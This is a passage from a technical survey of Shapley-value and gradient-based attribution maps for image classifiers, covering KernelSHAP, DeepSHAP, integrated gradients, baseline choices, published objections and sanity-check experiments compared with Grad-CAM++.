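| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
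| B, C, A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Average | 0.467 | 0.317 | 0.017 |

The averages sum to 0.8, the difference between the score of the whole image and the score with nothing visible. Simpler rules don't have this property. Hiding one region at a time from the whole image lowers the score by 0.5, 0.4 and 0, which sum to 0.9. Showing each region alone raises it by 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which sum to 0.6. Both rules also assign C zero, because C raises the score only when B is visible and A is not.

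The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to *v*(all parts) minus *v*(no parts). For attribution maps, this is the completeness property described earlier.
- **Symmetry:** two parts that make the same contribution to every coalition get the same value.
- **Dummy:** a part that never changes the score gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a game's score is the sum of two other games' scores, each part's value is the sum of its values in those two games.

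Additivity is the hardest axiom to justify. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that other rules for dividing the score are possible without it, and that game theorists have called it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms.

### From Shapley values to SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP as a framework for six existing explanation methods. All six approximate a classifier near one input by a sum,

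$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if part *i* is present and 0 if it is absent. In the three-region example, $\phi_0$ is 0.1 and the other coefficients are the Shapley values. The sum is exact for the whole image and for the empty one, but usually not in between. For A alone, it gives 0.567 instead of the true 0.5. A SHAP map thus describes the classifier as if each part made a fixed contribution, although the contribution of B in the example ranges from 0.2 to 0.4.

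Lundberg and Lee argue that only Shapley values satisfy three properties: local accuracy (the sum matches the real output for the intact input), missingness (an absent part gets no credit) and consistency (if the classifier changes so that a part contributes at least as much in every coalition, its score does not fall). In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that this argument also needs symmetry. A rule that always adds the parts in one fixed order satisfies all three properties too, but for the product of three equal inputs it gives the last input all the credit.

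Lundberg and Lee define *v(S)* as the classifier's expected output given the visible parts. They also asked people to divide the credit in two short problems, one about symptoms and one about prize money. SHAP matched the most common answers more closely than two rival methods did. This supports using Shapley values to share credit in problems that people can work out themselves, but it is little evidence of whether a SHAP map reflects what an image classifier uses.

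### Why exact values are out of reach

Exact Shapley values require the score of every coalition, and *n* parts form 2ⁿ coalitions. At 1,000 classifier runs per second, 20 regions would take about 17 minutes and 50 regions about 36,000 years. For the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, the number of coalitions has 15,105 digits. All the methods used on ordinary photographs therefore divide the image into fewer parts, sample the coalitions or make use of the network's structure.

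### KernelSHAP over superpixels

KernelSHAP needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier. On photographs, the players are usually superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. A common algorithm for making them is SLIC, which, as *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) explains, clusters pixels by their colour and position. A few hundred superpixels can replace tens of thousands of pixels. The software then proceeds as follows:

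1. It draws a sample of coalitions, each a list of superpixels to keep.
2. For each coalition, it fills the other superpixels with baseline content and records the class score.
3. It fits the sum *g(z)* to these scores by weighted linear regression.
4. It gives every pixel in a superpixel that superpixel's coefficient.

With *M* superpixels, the weight of a coalition *S* in the regression is

$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

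With ten superpixels, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. The regression therefore depends most on images with nearly everything hidden or nearly everything visible. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, which forces the scores to add up correctly. Lundberg and Lee prove that, with these weights and every coalition included, the coefficients are the Shapley values. In the three-region example, the six intermediate coalitions each have a weight of 1/3, and the fitted coefficients are 0.467, 0.317 and 0.017.

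The classifier must run once for each sampled coalition. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain images of handwritten digits, which are far smaller than photographs. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) also used 50,000 samples for one worked example, with a related sampling method, and reports that 1,000 samples took roughly an hour. With fewer samples, explaining the same image twice can produce noticeably different maps, which a detector could mistake for a difference between images.

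KernelSHAP over superpixels also assumes that the patches match the image features the classifier uses. If one patch covers both an ear and some background, the map cannot show their separate contributions. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) replaces the patches with nested shapes from the image but still uses KernelSHAP to score them.

### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP avoids running the network thousands of times by working backwards through it. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. For each small component of the network, DeepSHAP computes a multiplier by dividing the component's SHAP value by the difference between its input and the reference input. It then multiplies these multipliers along the path from the class score to the pixels, as backpropagation does with gradients. A pixel's score is its final multiplier times the difference between the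 pixel's value and its reference value.

If a ReLU has an input of 3 and a reference input of −1, its output rises from 0 to 3 while its input rises by 4, so the multiplier is 0.75, although the gradient at 3 is 1. The multiplier is calculated from the whole change from the reference, so it also works where a function has levelled off and its gradient is zero.

DeepSHAP needs roughly one backward pass for each reference image, and the software often averages the results over many references. To keep the computation this small, DeepSHAP assumes that Shapley values for the network's components combine into Shapley values for the whole network. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can fail even for the product of three inputs, all equal to 1 with a reference of 0. If the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, the scores for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it first multiplies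 $x_2$ by $x_3$, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The Shapley values for the whole function are 1/3 each. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different DeepSHAP maps.

Lundberg and Lee give exact rules for linear layers, max pooling and activation functions with one input. Attention layers in vision transformers multiply activations by one another, which none of these rules covers.

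### GradientSHAP and integrated gradients

Integrated gradients follows a straight path from a baseline *x′* to the image *x*, so that the whole image fades in together. The score of pixel *i* is

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t\,(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In practice, the software averages the gradient over a number of points on the path. Each point takes one backward pass, so the computing time depends on the number of points and hardly at all on the number of pixels. The scores add up to *f(x)* − *f(x′)*, apart from the averaging error.

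Integrated gradients is closely related to the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each pixel's change from baseline to image into many small steps and treat every step as a player. As the steps shrink, the Shapley values of a pixel's steps add up to its integrated gradient, provided the function is smooth. Ordinary Shapley values are calculated by changing each pixel in one jump, so the results can differ. For the function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ with inputs of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

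GradientSHAP replaces the single baseline with a collection of background images. For each sample, it picks a background image and a random point between that image and the one it is explaining, computes the gradient there and multiplies it by the difference between the two images. The map is the average of these products over all samples. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) used the SHAP package's version with 20 samples in its experiments. With so few samples, the scores may add up only approximately. The method needs access to gradients, and it assumes that the classifier's behaviour on blends of two photographs is informative about its behaviour on the original.

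### The partition method

SHAP's partition method uses only masked images, like KernelSHAP, but it chooses the regions as it goes. It starts with the whole image, cuts it in half along the longer side and scores the two halves. It then keeps splitting whichever region has the largest total score until it reaches its limit on classifier runs. A region that it never splits gets a single score, spread evenly over its pixels, so the map has fine detail only where the method has made many splits.

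The scores are Owen values, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups, which leaves out orders where an outsider joins between members of the same group. If the first cut separates A from B and C, A cannot come between them, and averaging over the four remaining orders gives 0.45, 0.325 and 0.025 for A, B and C. If the first cut separates C from A and B, the values are 0.475, 0.325 and 0. All three sets of values sum to 0.8, but whether C gets any credit depends on where the first cut falls.

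Splitting a region doubles the number of pieces, and the method has to score each half both with and without the other half. According to Rashid and colleagues, the number of runs needed to split everywhere to a depth of *d* therefore grows as 4ᵈ. Dividing a 224 by 224 image into tiles of 28 by 28 pixels takes six levels of cuts, and 4⁶ is 4,096. Tiles of 14 by 14 pixels take eight levels, and 4⁸ is 65,536. A typical limit of 100 to 1,000 runs allows only a small part of this splitting.

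Rectangular cuts often run through objects, so Rashid and colleagues build the hierarchy from regions of similar colour, and report that their maps locate objects with fewer classifier runs. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, save runs by scoring the four quadrants of an image, which takes 16 runs, and subdividing only those with a positive score. Their guarantee holds for problems where a single part can determine the answer, such as one infected cell in a blood smear. A panda that the classifier recognises only from its ears and face together would not satisfy that condition.

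### What it means for a part to be absent

An image classifier has no input value for a missing part, so the software has to fill each hidden part with something. Teneggi and colleagues use the average over the training images, *MorphoSHAP* uses mid-grey, and *Fair Indivisible Payoffs* uses the average of 50 random images. Other options are black, a blurred copy of the image, or pixels from a randomly chosen photograph. Changing the fill changes *v(S)*, which defines the game.

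With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero. Hiding it doesn't change the image, so $v(S \cup \{i\})$ equals $v(S)$ for every coalition $S$. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ in the formula for integrated gradients is also zero. A panda's black ears and eye patches thus get no credit, however much the classifier depends on them, and a white baseline has the same effect on its white fur.

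Suppose the panda logit contains the term −2*x* for one pixel, so a darker pixel is stronger evidence for a panda. The pixel's contribution is −2(*x* − *x′*), where *x′* is its baseline value. If the pixel is black, it contributes 0 with a black baseline, 1 with a mid-grey baseline and 2 with a white baseline, even though the classifier and the image are the same.

A blurred copy keeps the approximate colours and large shapes of the image, so most of the credit goes to edges and texture. The middle of a large black patch still gets little credit because blurring leaves it almost black.

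Averaged and sampled content can produce different scores. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the product of two inputs that are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The average output over sampled inputs is 0.5, but the output at the averaged input, where both values are 0.5, is 0.25. When both inputs are 1, each gets a score of 0.25 with the sampled baseline and 0.375 with the averaged one. An average of many photographs is also a brownish haze unlike any of them, while a sampled photograph may contain objects that affect the class score. The software reduces that effect by averaging over many samples, which takes more computation.

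### Independent replacement or conditioning

Lundberg and Lee's definition requires whatever fills the hidden parts of an image to fit the visible parts. If the visible half shows half a panda's face, the other half should come from images that plausibly complete the panda. Most software instead fills in hidden parts regardless of what is visible. Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP does this too, although its definition conditions on the visible parts.

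Conditioning can give credit to parts of an image that don't affect the classifier's output. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, a function returns *y*² and doesn't use *x*. Most of the data consists of the (*x*, *y*) pairs (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the pair (5, 5) is very rare. At (5, 5) the output is 25, which is 22.5 above the average. Knowing that *x* is 5 reveals that *y* is 5, so conditioning splits the 22.5 equally between them. Independent replacement gives *x* no credit. Similarly, if pandas usually appear with bamboo, conditioning may credit the bamboo even when only the animal affects the classifier's output.

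Conditioning is also hard with photographs. A few exact pixel values may match only one training image or none, so the software would need a separate model to generate plausible values for the remaining pixels. The map would then depend on that model as well as on the classifier.

Independent replacement explains what the classifier computes, but it tests the classifier on unnatural images, such as half a panda joined to half a kitchen. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. They cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so KernelSHAP's explanations made them look fair. Independent replacement is still the better choice for finding out what a classifier uses, because it cannot credit a part that never affects the output, although the scores partly reflect how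 the classifier handles unnatural images.

### Objections to Shapley-based explanations

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness of the Shapley value means little in practice, because it applies only after someone has chosen *v*. Different choices of *v* give different maps, each the unique solution for its own *v*. They propose stating one baseline explicitly, and prove that Shapley values with a fixed baseline are the only scores that satisfy a longer list of axioms, which includes indifference to the units of measurement. They also prove that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a slightly different list. Fixing the baseline therefore narrows the options but still leaves more than one, and a result about SHAP maps applies only to the variant and baseline that produced them.

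Kumar and colleagues object that, even after *v* is chosen, the SHAP scores depend on how the input is divided into players. Suppose that either A or B alone raises the class score by 0.6, and adding the other has no further effect. Each gets 0.3. If an exact copy of B is added as a third player, each gets 0.2, so A loses a third of its credit although the model behaves as before. Superpixel software can produce the same effect by splitting B in two when either half is enough to raise the class score by 0.6.

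Kumar and colleagues also show that Shapley values can hide differences between inputs. When a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share of the output, even if one value is far larger than the rest. A positive score also doesn't mean that increasing an input will increase the output. For $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, with *x* drawn from a standard normal distribution, an input of 1 gets a score of 2, yet any increase in *x* lowers the output. They cite interviews and a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP and trusted it too much.

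A partial defence of Shapley values is that they account for how a region's importance can depend on which other regions are present. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) acknowledges the limits that Kumar and colleagues describe, but notes that hiding one region or taking a local gradient does not account for this dependence. Kumar and colleagues accept Shapley values in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. When the regions are fixed and the baseline is stated, a region's score can be interpreted as the average change in the class score when the region's real content replaces the baseline content. A detector can work even with imperfect explanations, as long as they differ consistently between ordinary and adversarial images.

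Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, make a more basic objection. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. Their example function takes three binary inputs and outputs $x_2$ if $x_1$ is 1 and $x_3$ if $x_1$ is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the first two values are the only minimal set that guarantees the output of 0, so the third feature is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is 1/8. For the input (1, 1, 1), the first feature is relevant but has a Shapley value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for Boolean functions of any number of variables, irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones.

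The 1/8 comes from coalitions that leave out $x_1$, because learning that $x_3$ is 1 makes an output of 1 more likely when $x_1$ is unknown. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already argued that Shapley values, which average over inputs near the one being explained, and minimal sufficient sets, which concern only that input, are equally valid kinds of explanation. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this defence of Shapley values because a feature that plays no part in explaining the prediction or in creating an adversarial example can have the largest Shapley value.

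Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, later attributed the known failures to *v*, not to the Shapley value itself, and proposed other choices of *v* that avoid them. The fixed baseline common in image software does not solve the problem. With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), the scores for the input (1, 0, 1) are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The irrelevant third feature gets a large score, and the relevant second feature gets zero because it equals its baseline, as a black pixel equals a black baseline.

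These examples show that a high SHAP score does not prove that the prediction depended on that part of the image. The examples are small Boolean functions, for which a computer can check every input, so it is unknown how often such failures occur in image classifiers. Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the SHAP software's rankings with those from exact Shapley values for 3,200 predictions by small models, and the order was entirely correct for only 113 (3.5%). Approximation can therefore add its own errors, although these results do not give an error rate for photographs.

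### SHAP maps compared with Grad-CAM++ heatmaps

A SHAP map can show evidence against a class. A region with a negative score lowers the class score on average, whereas Grad-CAM++ sets negative totals to zero. SHAP scores are also in the same units as the class score, so they can be compared across images. If the class score is a logit and both images use the same baseline, a region that scores 3 in one image contributes three times as much to the logit as a region that scores 1 in the other. Rescaled Grad-CAM++ heatmaps cannot be compared this way. KernelSHAP and the partition method also work without access to the network's internals.

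A Grad-CAM++ heatmap shows where one layer's positive evidence for the class lies when the network processes the actual image. It needs no baseline, so a panda's black ears can appear bright in the heatmap, and it does not depend on how the classifier responds to grey patches or mixed photographs. It also takes little compute, and in ordinary use the same image always gives the same heatmap.

When SHAP hides a region of an adversarial image, it removes both the original content and the attacker's alteration. A high "gibbon" score for that region could come from either, or from the two in combination. Grad-CAM++ cannot separate them either, but it computes its heatmap from an image that contains the whole perturbation, while most of the images SHAP uses contain only part of it.

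## Tests of whether the maps reflect what the classifier uses

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for an ordinary photograph, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They change the classifier and check whether the map changes, add a feature whose role they control, or alter the pixels with the highest attributions and measure the effect on the class score. Most of these studies used Grad-CAM and gradient-based methods related to SHAP, so extending their results to Grad-CAM++ and KernelSHAP often relies on argument rather than direct tests.

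### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers and recomputed its maps. The randomised network has the same layers but computes a different function, so a faithful method should produce a different map. A map that stays the same cannot help find a fault in the trained network. With Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, they randomised the layers in 17 stages, starting from the output layer, until no learned weights remained. They also randomised one layer at a time while the others kept their learned weights, and repeated the tests on small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

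Another experiment used a network trained on shuffled labels. Such a network can reach 95% accuracy on its training images only by memorising them, and it does no better than chance on new images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed in both experiments. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Shuffling the labels changed the guided backpropagation maps, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Guided Grad-CAM++ takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, so it probably has the same fault.

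Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several stages of randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by absolute score was still similar to the original. But when Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by signed score, the correlation with the original ranking fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. A person looking at the picture might not have noticed this change.

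Part of the reason is that convolutions pick out edges even with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. It is constant in uniform areas, where they are all in the same state, and changes at edges, where the pattern of active ReLUs changes. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no classifier, produces pictures very similar to the maps.

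Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM++ or SHAP, and Grad-CAM's success does not show that Grad-CAM++ would pass. In a standard convolutional network, Grad-CAM++ never gives a feature map a negative weight. If only the final layer is randomised, its heatmap is still a sum of the same feature maps with positive weights. With hundreds of feature maps, the sum would probably resemble the layer's overall activity. Grad-CAM would give many of the feature maps negative weights, which should change its heatmap more. The Grad-CAM++ heatmap may therefore change less than Grad-CAM's until the convolutional layers are randomised too.

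*AgroXAI* describes a randomisation test of Grad-CAM++ on a Swin transformer that classifies plant diseases. The test resets the classification head, the last stage or the last two stages, each time in a fresh copy of the trained network, and compares the new heatmaps for 30 images with the originals. Low correlation would show that the heatmap depends on learned weights, but *AgroXAI* does not treat it as evidence that the heatmap finds the diseased tissue. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* reports that randomisation clearly changed Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-ray classifiers, based on four images per network.

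### DeepSHAP and the input multiplier

Integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP all multiply a quantity from the network by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between a pixel and its baseline value. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed maps with and without this multiplier while randomising an Inception network layer by layer.

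With the multiplier, the integrated gradients maps kept the structure of the image. Without it, they looked random from the third layer onwards, and their similarity to the original map was about half as high, as measured by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two pictures. DeepSHAP (which Kokhlikyan and colleagues call DeepLIFT SHAP) and GradientSHAP also responded to randomisation without the multiplier. The team checked the similarity scores on only ten images.

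The multiplier has this effect because it does not depend on the network. For example, one pixel might differ from its baseline by 0.9 and its neighbour by 0.1. If random weights of similar size multiply these differences, the first score will typically be about nine times the second.

However, the scores can be correct even when an outline survives randomisation. In a linear classifier, the weight times $x_i - x'_i$ is exactly what the pixel contributes, even if the weights are random. The outline only means that a person cannot tell from the picture whether the network has learned anything. Without the multiplier, the scores measure average sensitivity and no longer add up to the change in the class score. A detector that uses SHAP values should probably keep their signs, since the absolute values depend heavily on the image itself.

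### Objections to the randomisation test

An MNIST image contains a digit and nothing else. A random network responds to the digit too, so a map that highlights it may be right for both the trained and the random network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps are then no evidence against the method. They designed tasks in which the two networks should use different parts of the image:

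- The lower half of some digits was missing, and the network had to detect which digits were incomplete.
- A digit shared the image with a rectangle or a circle. One network classified the digit and another classified the added shape.
- Two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, appeared together, but only one of them determined the label.

On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the tasks with two objects, it also highlighted the object that determined the label. The method can therefore respond to what a network has learned. But the original failure still matters for users with ordinary photographs of one centred object. The evidence is also limited to example maps for two methods, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient.

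Yona and Greenfeld add that passing the test may be too weak a requirement to separate good methods from bad ones. This seems right, since a method that used the weights only to generate random noise would pass.

Whether a method passes can also depend on the choice of images and measurements. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), Grad-CAM maps again changed greatly under randomisation. Plain gradient maps did not, although they had passed the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. The medical study measured both rank correlation and how well the maps overlapped with boxes around abnormalities.

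SSIM can be misleading when a network leaves its own pattern on every map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised three networks that locate objects in images. With random weights, Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern. The maps scored as similar on SSIM because of this pattern, even though it had shifted across the image. They also scored the maps by eye for 15 images, with higher scores for a stronger response to randomisation. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. They conclude that the result depends more on the network than on the explanation method. However, EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation works like the plain gradient on that network, and the score of 7 is little evidence about the method in its usual form.

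A similarity score is easier to interpret with reference values. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* uses two. The ceiling is the agreement between maps from two halves of a set of 25 trained classification heads, and the floor is the agreement between an image's map and the map of a different image of the same class. If the similarity stays near the ceiling after randomisation, the map does not depend on the network.

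### A watermark on photographs of cats and dogs

Researchers can plant a feature in a classifier's training images and control whether it helps predict the label. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (February 2026) trained small convolutional networks in three settings, using 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a pale, translucent watermark. In the confounded setting, 80% of dog images and 20% of cat images had the watermark, so it helped predict the label. In the balanced setting, half the images of each class had it, so it carried no information about the label. In the no-watermark setting, the watermark appeared only in later tests.

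The confounded networks' performance confirmed that they relied on the watermark. Their AUC (here, the probability that a random dog image gets a higher dog score than a random cat image) was 0.92 on test images with the same mix of watermarks, but fell to 0.79 on the balanced test images and 0.86 on images without watermarks. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on all three sets.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps for every test image with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image, so a value of 2 means the watermark's average was twice the image's. If the maps revealed what each network had learned to rely on, the watermark should have scored high mainly for the confounded networks. The table lists the value for cat images first, then the value for dog images, all with the watermark.

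| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 1.87 / 1.79 | 1.70 / 1.63 | 2.38 / 2.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 / 1.80 | 1.72 / 1.64 | 2.44 / 2.31 |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 / 1.36 | 1.36 / 1.21 | 1.82 / 1.72 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, ε rule | 1.97 / 1.84 | 1.76 / 1.65 | 2.32 / 2.17 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, αβ rule | 2.11 / 1.94 | 1.77 / 1.62 | 3.18 / 2.87 |
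| Edge filter (no classifier) | 1.79 / 1.58 | 1.79 / 1.58 | 1.79 / 1.58 |

Deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation both carry a class score back through the network under modified rules. The watermark stood out in every setting, and most for the networks trained without it. On images without the watermark, GradientSHAP gave the area where it would have been values between 1.03 and 1.19. The edge filter, which uses no classifier, gave values in the same range as most of the attribution methods. Clark and colleagues conclude that visually prominent structure in the test image affects the maps far more than what the network has learned does.

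For GradientSHAP, the presence of the watermark explained 63% of the variation in importance across all three settings. The difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2% of the variation in those two settings. But the 2% figure includes images without the watermark, which add a great deal of variation that training could not explain. For watermarked images alone, the published means and standard errors imply a larger difference. If the importance values roughly follow a bell curve, a random image has a higher value under confounded training than another random image of the same class under balanced training about 68% of the time. This is better than chance, but far too weak to diagnose a classifier from one map.

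The high values for the no-watermark networks may also be partly correct. Their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when most of the dog images and few of the cat images had the watermark. The watermark must have changed their outputs, apparently by lowering the dog score, so a faithful map should assign it some importance. Clark and colleagues ask whether the maps single out features that are informative about the label, which differs from faithfulness because a classifier can react to an uninformative feature.

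The balanced networks could also have used the watermark. Clark and colleagues point out that a network may use the watermark's brightness to correct for how it hides the animal underneath. Even then, the map cannot be used to distinguish a network that takes a shortcut from one that corrects for an obstruction.

A further experiment reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The classifiers performed about as well as before, but GradientSHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark. This is probably because the baseline was zero in both cases, which means black in the usual encoding and white in the reversed one. A pale watermark is far from black and close to white, so the multiplier raises its scores in the usual encoding and lowers them in the reversed one. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still gave the watermark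 extra importance.

Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern when they brightened or darkened whole photographs of animals and vehicles. For every method except deconvolution, brighter images got higher scores for lightness, whether or not lightness had helped predict the label in training.

These results are a serious warning about GradientSHAP with a zero baseline. They are weaker evidence about other forms of SHAP, and they include no CAM-type methods. The main networks had three convolutional layers and used images of 128 by 128 pixels. The analysis also discarded the signs of the scores, which had responded most to the network in the randomisation tests.

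### Heat in regions the network cannot use

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a version of VGG-16 that cannot use the bottom of an image. They permanently set to zero the weights that connect the lower nine rows of the last 14 by 14 grid to the first fully connected layer. Convolutions still carry some information up across this boundary, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output at all. The correct class was among the network's top five for 87.0% of ImageNet images.

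One study tested a network on images with two objects of the same class, one of them in a region the network could not use. Any heat in that region is an error, yet most of the CAM-type methods examined, including Grad-CAM, can produce it. The study attributes the error to these methods giving each feature map a single weight, although later layers may use some of the map's cells and ignore others.

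Suppose a feature map has four cells with activations of 0, 1, 3 and 0, and the class score is the sum of the first two. The gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so Grad-CAM's weight is 0.5 and its heatmap is 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 0. The third cell is the hottest, though it doesn't affect the score. The closed form of Grad-CAM++ gives a weight of 1/3 and a heatmap of 0, 0.33, 1 and 0, which looks the same as Grad-CAM's after rescaling. LayerCAM uses the gradient at each cell, so it gives the third cell a value of zero.

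Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyze an untrained network with one convolutional layer and a linear classifier that cannot use the lower half of the image. They prove that if the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive for any patch that is not completely black, including patches in the lower half. The proof applies only to random initial weights, so they also tested a trained network.

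Grad-CAM++ may be more prone to this error than Grad-CAM, whose negative weights can cancel heat in an unused region.

This problem depends heavily on the network's design. VGG-16 and AlexNet have fully connected layers that can treat each position differently. ResNet-50 has the pooling layer that CAM requires, so using one weight per feature map loses no information. A bright area in a ResNet-50 heatmap is therefore better evidence of what the classifier used than one in a VGG-16 heatmap.

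### Deleting and inserting pixels

Poppi and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on Grad-CAM++. Deletion removes pixels in order of their Grad-CAM++ scores, highest first, and insertion restores them in the same order. If the ranking is faithful, the class score should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion. The area under the curve of the class score summarises each test.

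In the earlier example, the Shapley values rank region A first, B second and C third. Deleting the regions in that order takes the class score from 0.9 to 0.4, then 0.1 and 0.1, while inserting them takes it from 0.1 to 0.5, then 0.9 and 0.9. The areas under the curves are 0.33 for deletion and 0.63 for insertion. If B came before A, they would be 0.37 and 0.57, which is worse on both tests. Both tests use only the order of the regions, so they can't show whether the sizes of the Shapley values are meaningful.

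As with the grey squares described earlier, the altered images can disturb the classifier simply because they are unlike its training data. In the watermark experiment, a pattern absent from training lowered the AUC of the no-watermark networks by 0.05. Training a new classifier on the altered images would remove this mismatch, but the test would then examine a different classifier.

SHAP also has a built-in advantage if the test fills the deleted pixels with SHAP's own baseline. KernelSHAP computes its scores from the classifier's responses to images masked this way, so the test partly checks how well SHAP has summarised those responses. A good result does not show that the responses reveal how the classifier treats an intact photograph. Clark and colleagues add that tests which measure the fall in performance give maps credit for highlighting features that help the classifier but carry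 no information about the label.

Grad-CAM++ has better deletion and insertion scores than Grad-CAM, which is evidence that it ranks pixels by importance better under one way of altering images. This advantage may not carry over to adversarial images. Removing any large part of such an image also removes part of the perturbation, so the score of the wrong class may fall sharply even if the ranking is poor.

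### An impossibility theorem

SHAP and integrated gradients are often recommended because they satisfy formal axioms. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that two of these axioms do not guarantee correct answers about how a model behaves near an input. One is completeness, which takes this form when the baseline is a distribution μ:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)].$$

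The baseline may also be a single image. The other axiom, linearity as they define it, applies to a model that is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. Each input must then get the same score as if its function were the whole model.

For such a model, the two axioms leave only one possible score for each input:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

The score compares the function's value at the input with its values at the baseline. It contains no information about which way the function is heading at the input. Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.5, the baseline is 0, and the function's values at these points are 1 and 0. The pixel's score is 1 for all of these functions:

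- The output rises steadily, so a brighter pixel would increase it.
- The output reaches 1 when the pixel value is 0.3 and then stays level, so a small change at 0.5 has no effect.
- The output reaches 2 when the pixel value is 0.4 and then falls steeply through 1, so a brighter pixel would reduce it.

The score alone isn't enough to tell which of these functions the model uses. Conversely, models that behave identically near the input can get different scores if they differ near the baseline, far from the input.

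Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of attribution scores as a statistical test. A user looks at the scores and decides between two hypotheses about the model, for example that its output rises or that it falls as a feature increases. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, and specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis when the null is true. Someone who ignores the map and rejects the null hypothesis with probability *p* has a sensitivity of *p* and a specificity of 1 − *p*, for a total of 1. They prove that no rule based only on complete and linear attributions can guarantee a higher total.

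The result depends on two conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user wants to know about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either kind of local behaviour with many different shapes elsewhere.

ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the richness condition because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function. Linear models do not meet it, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

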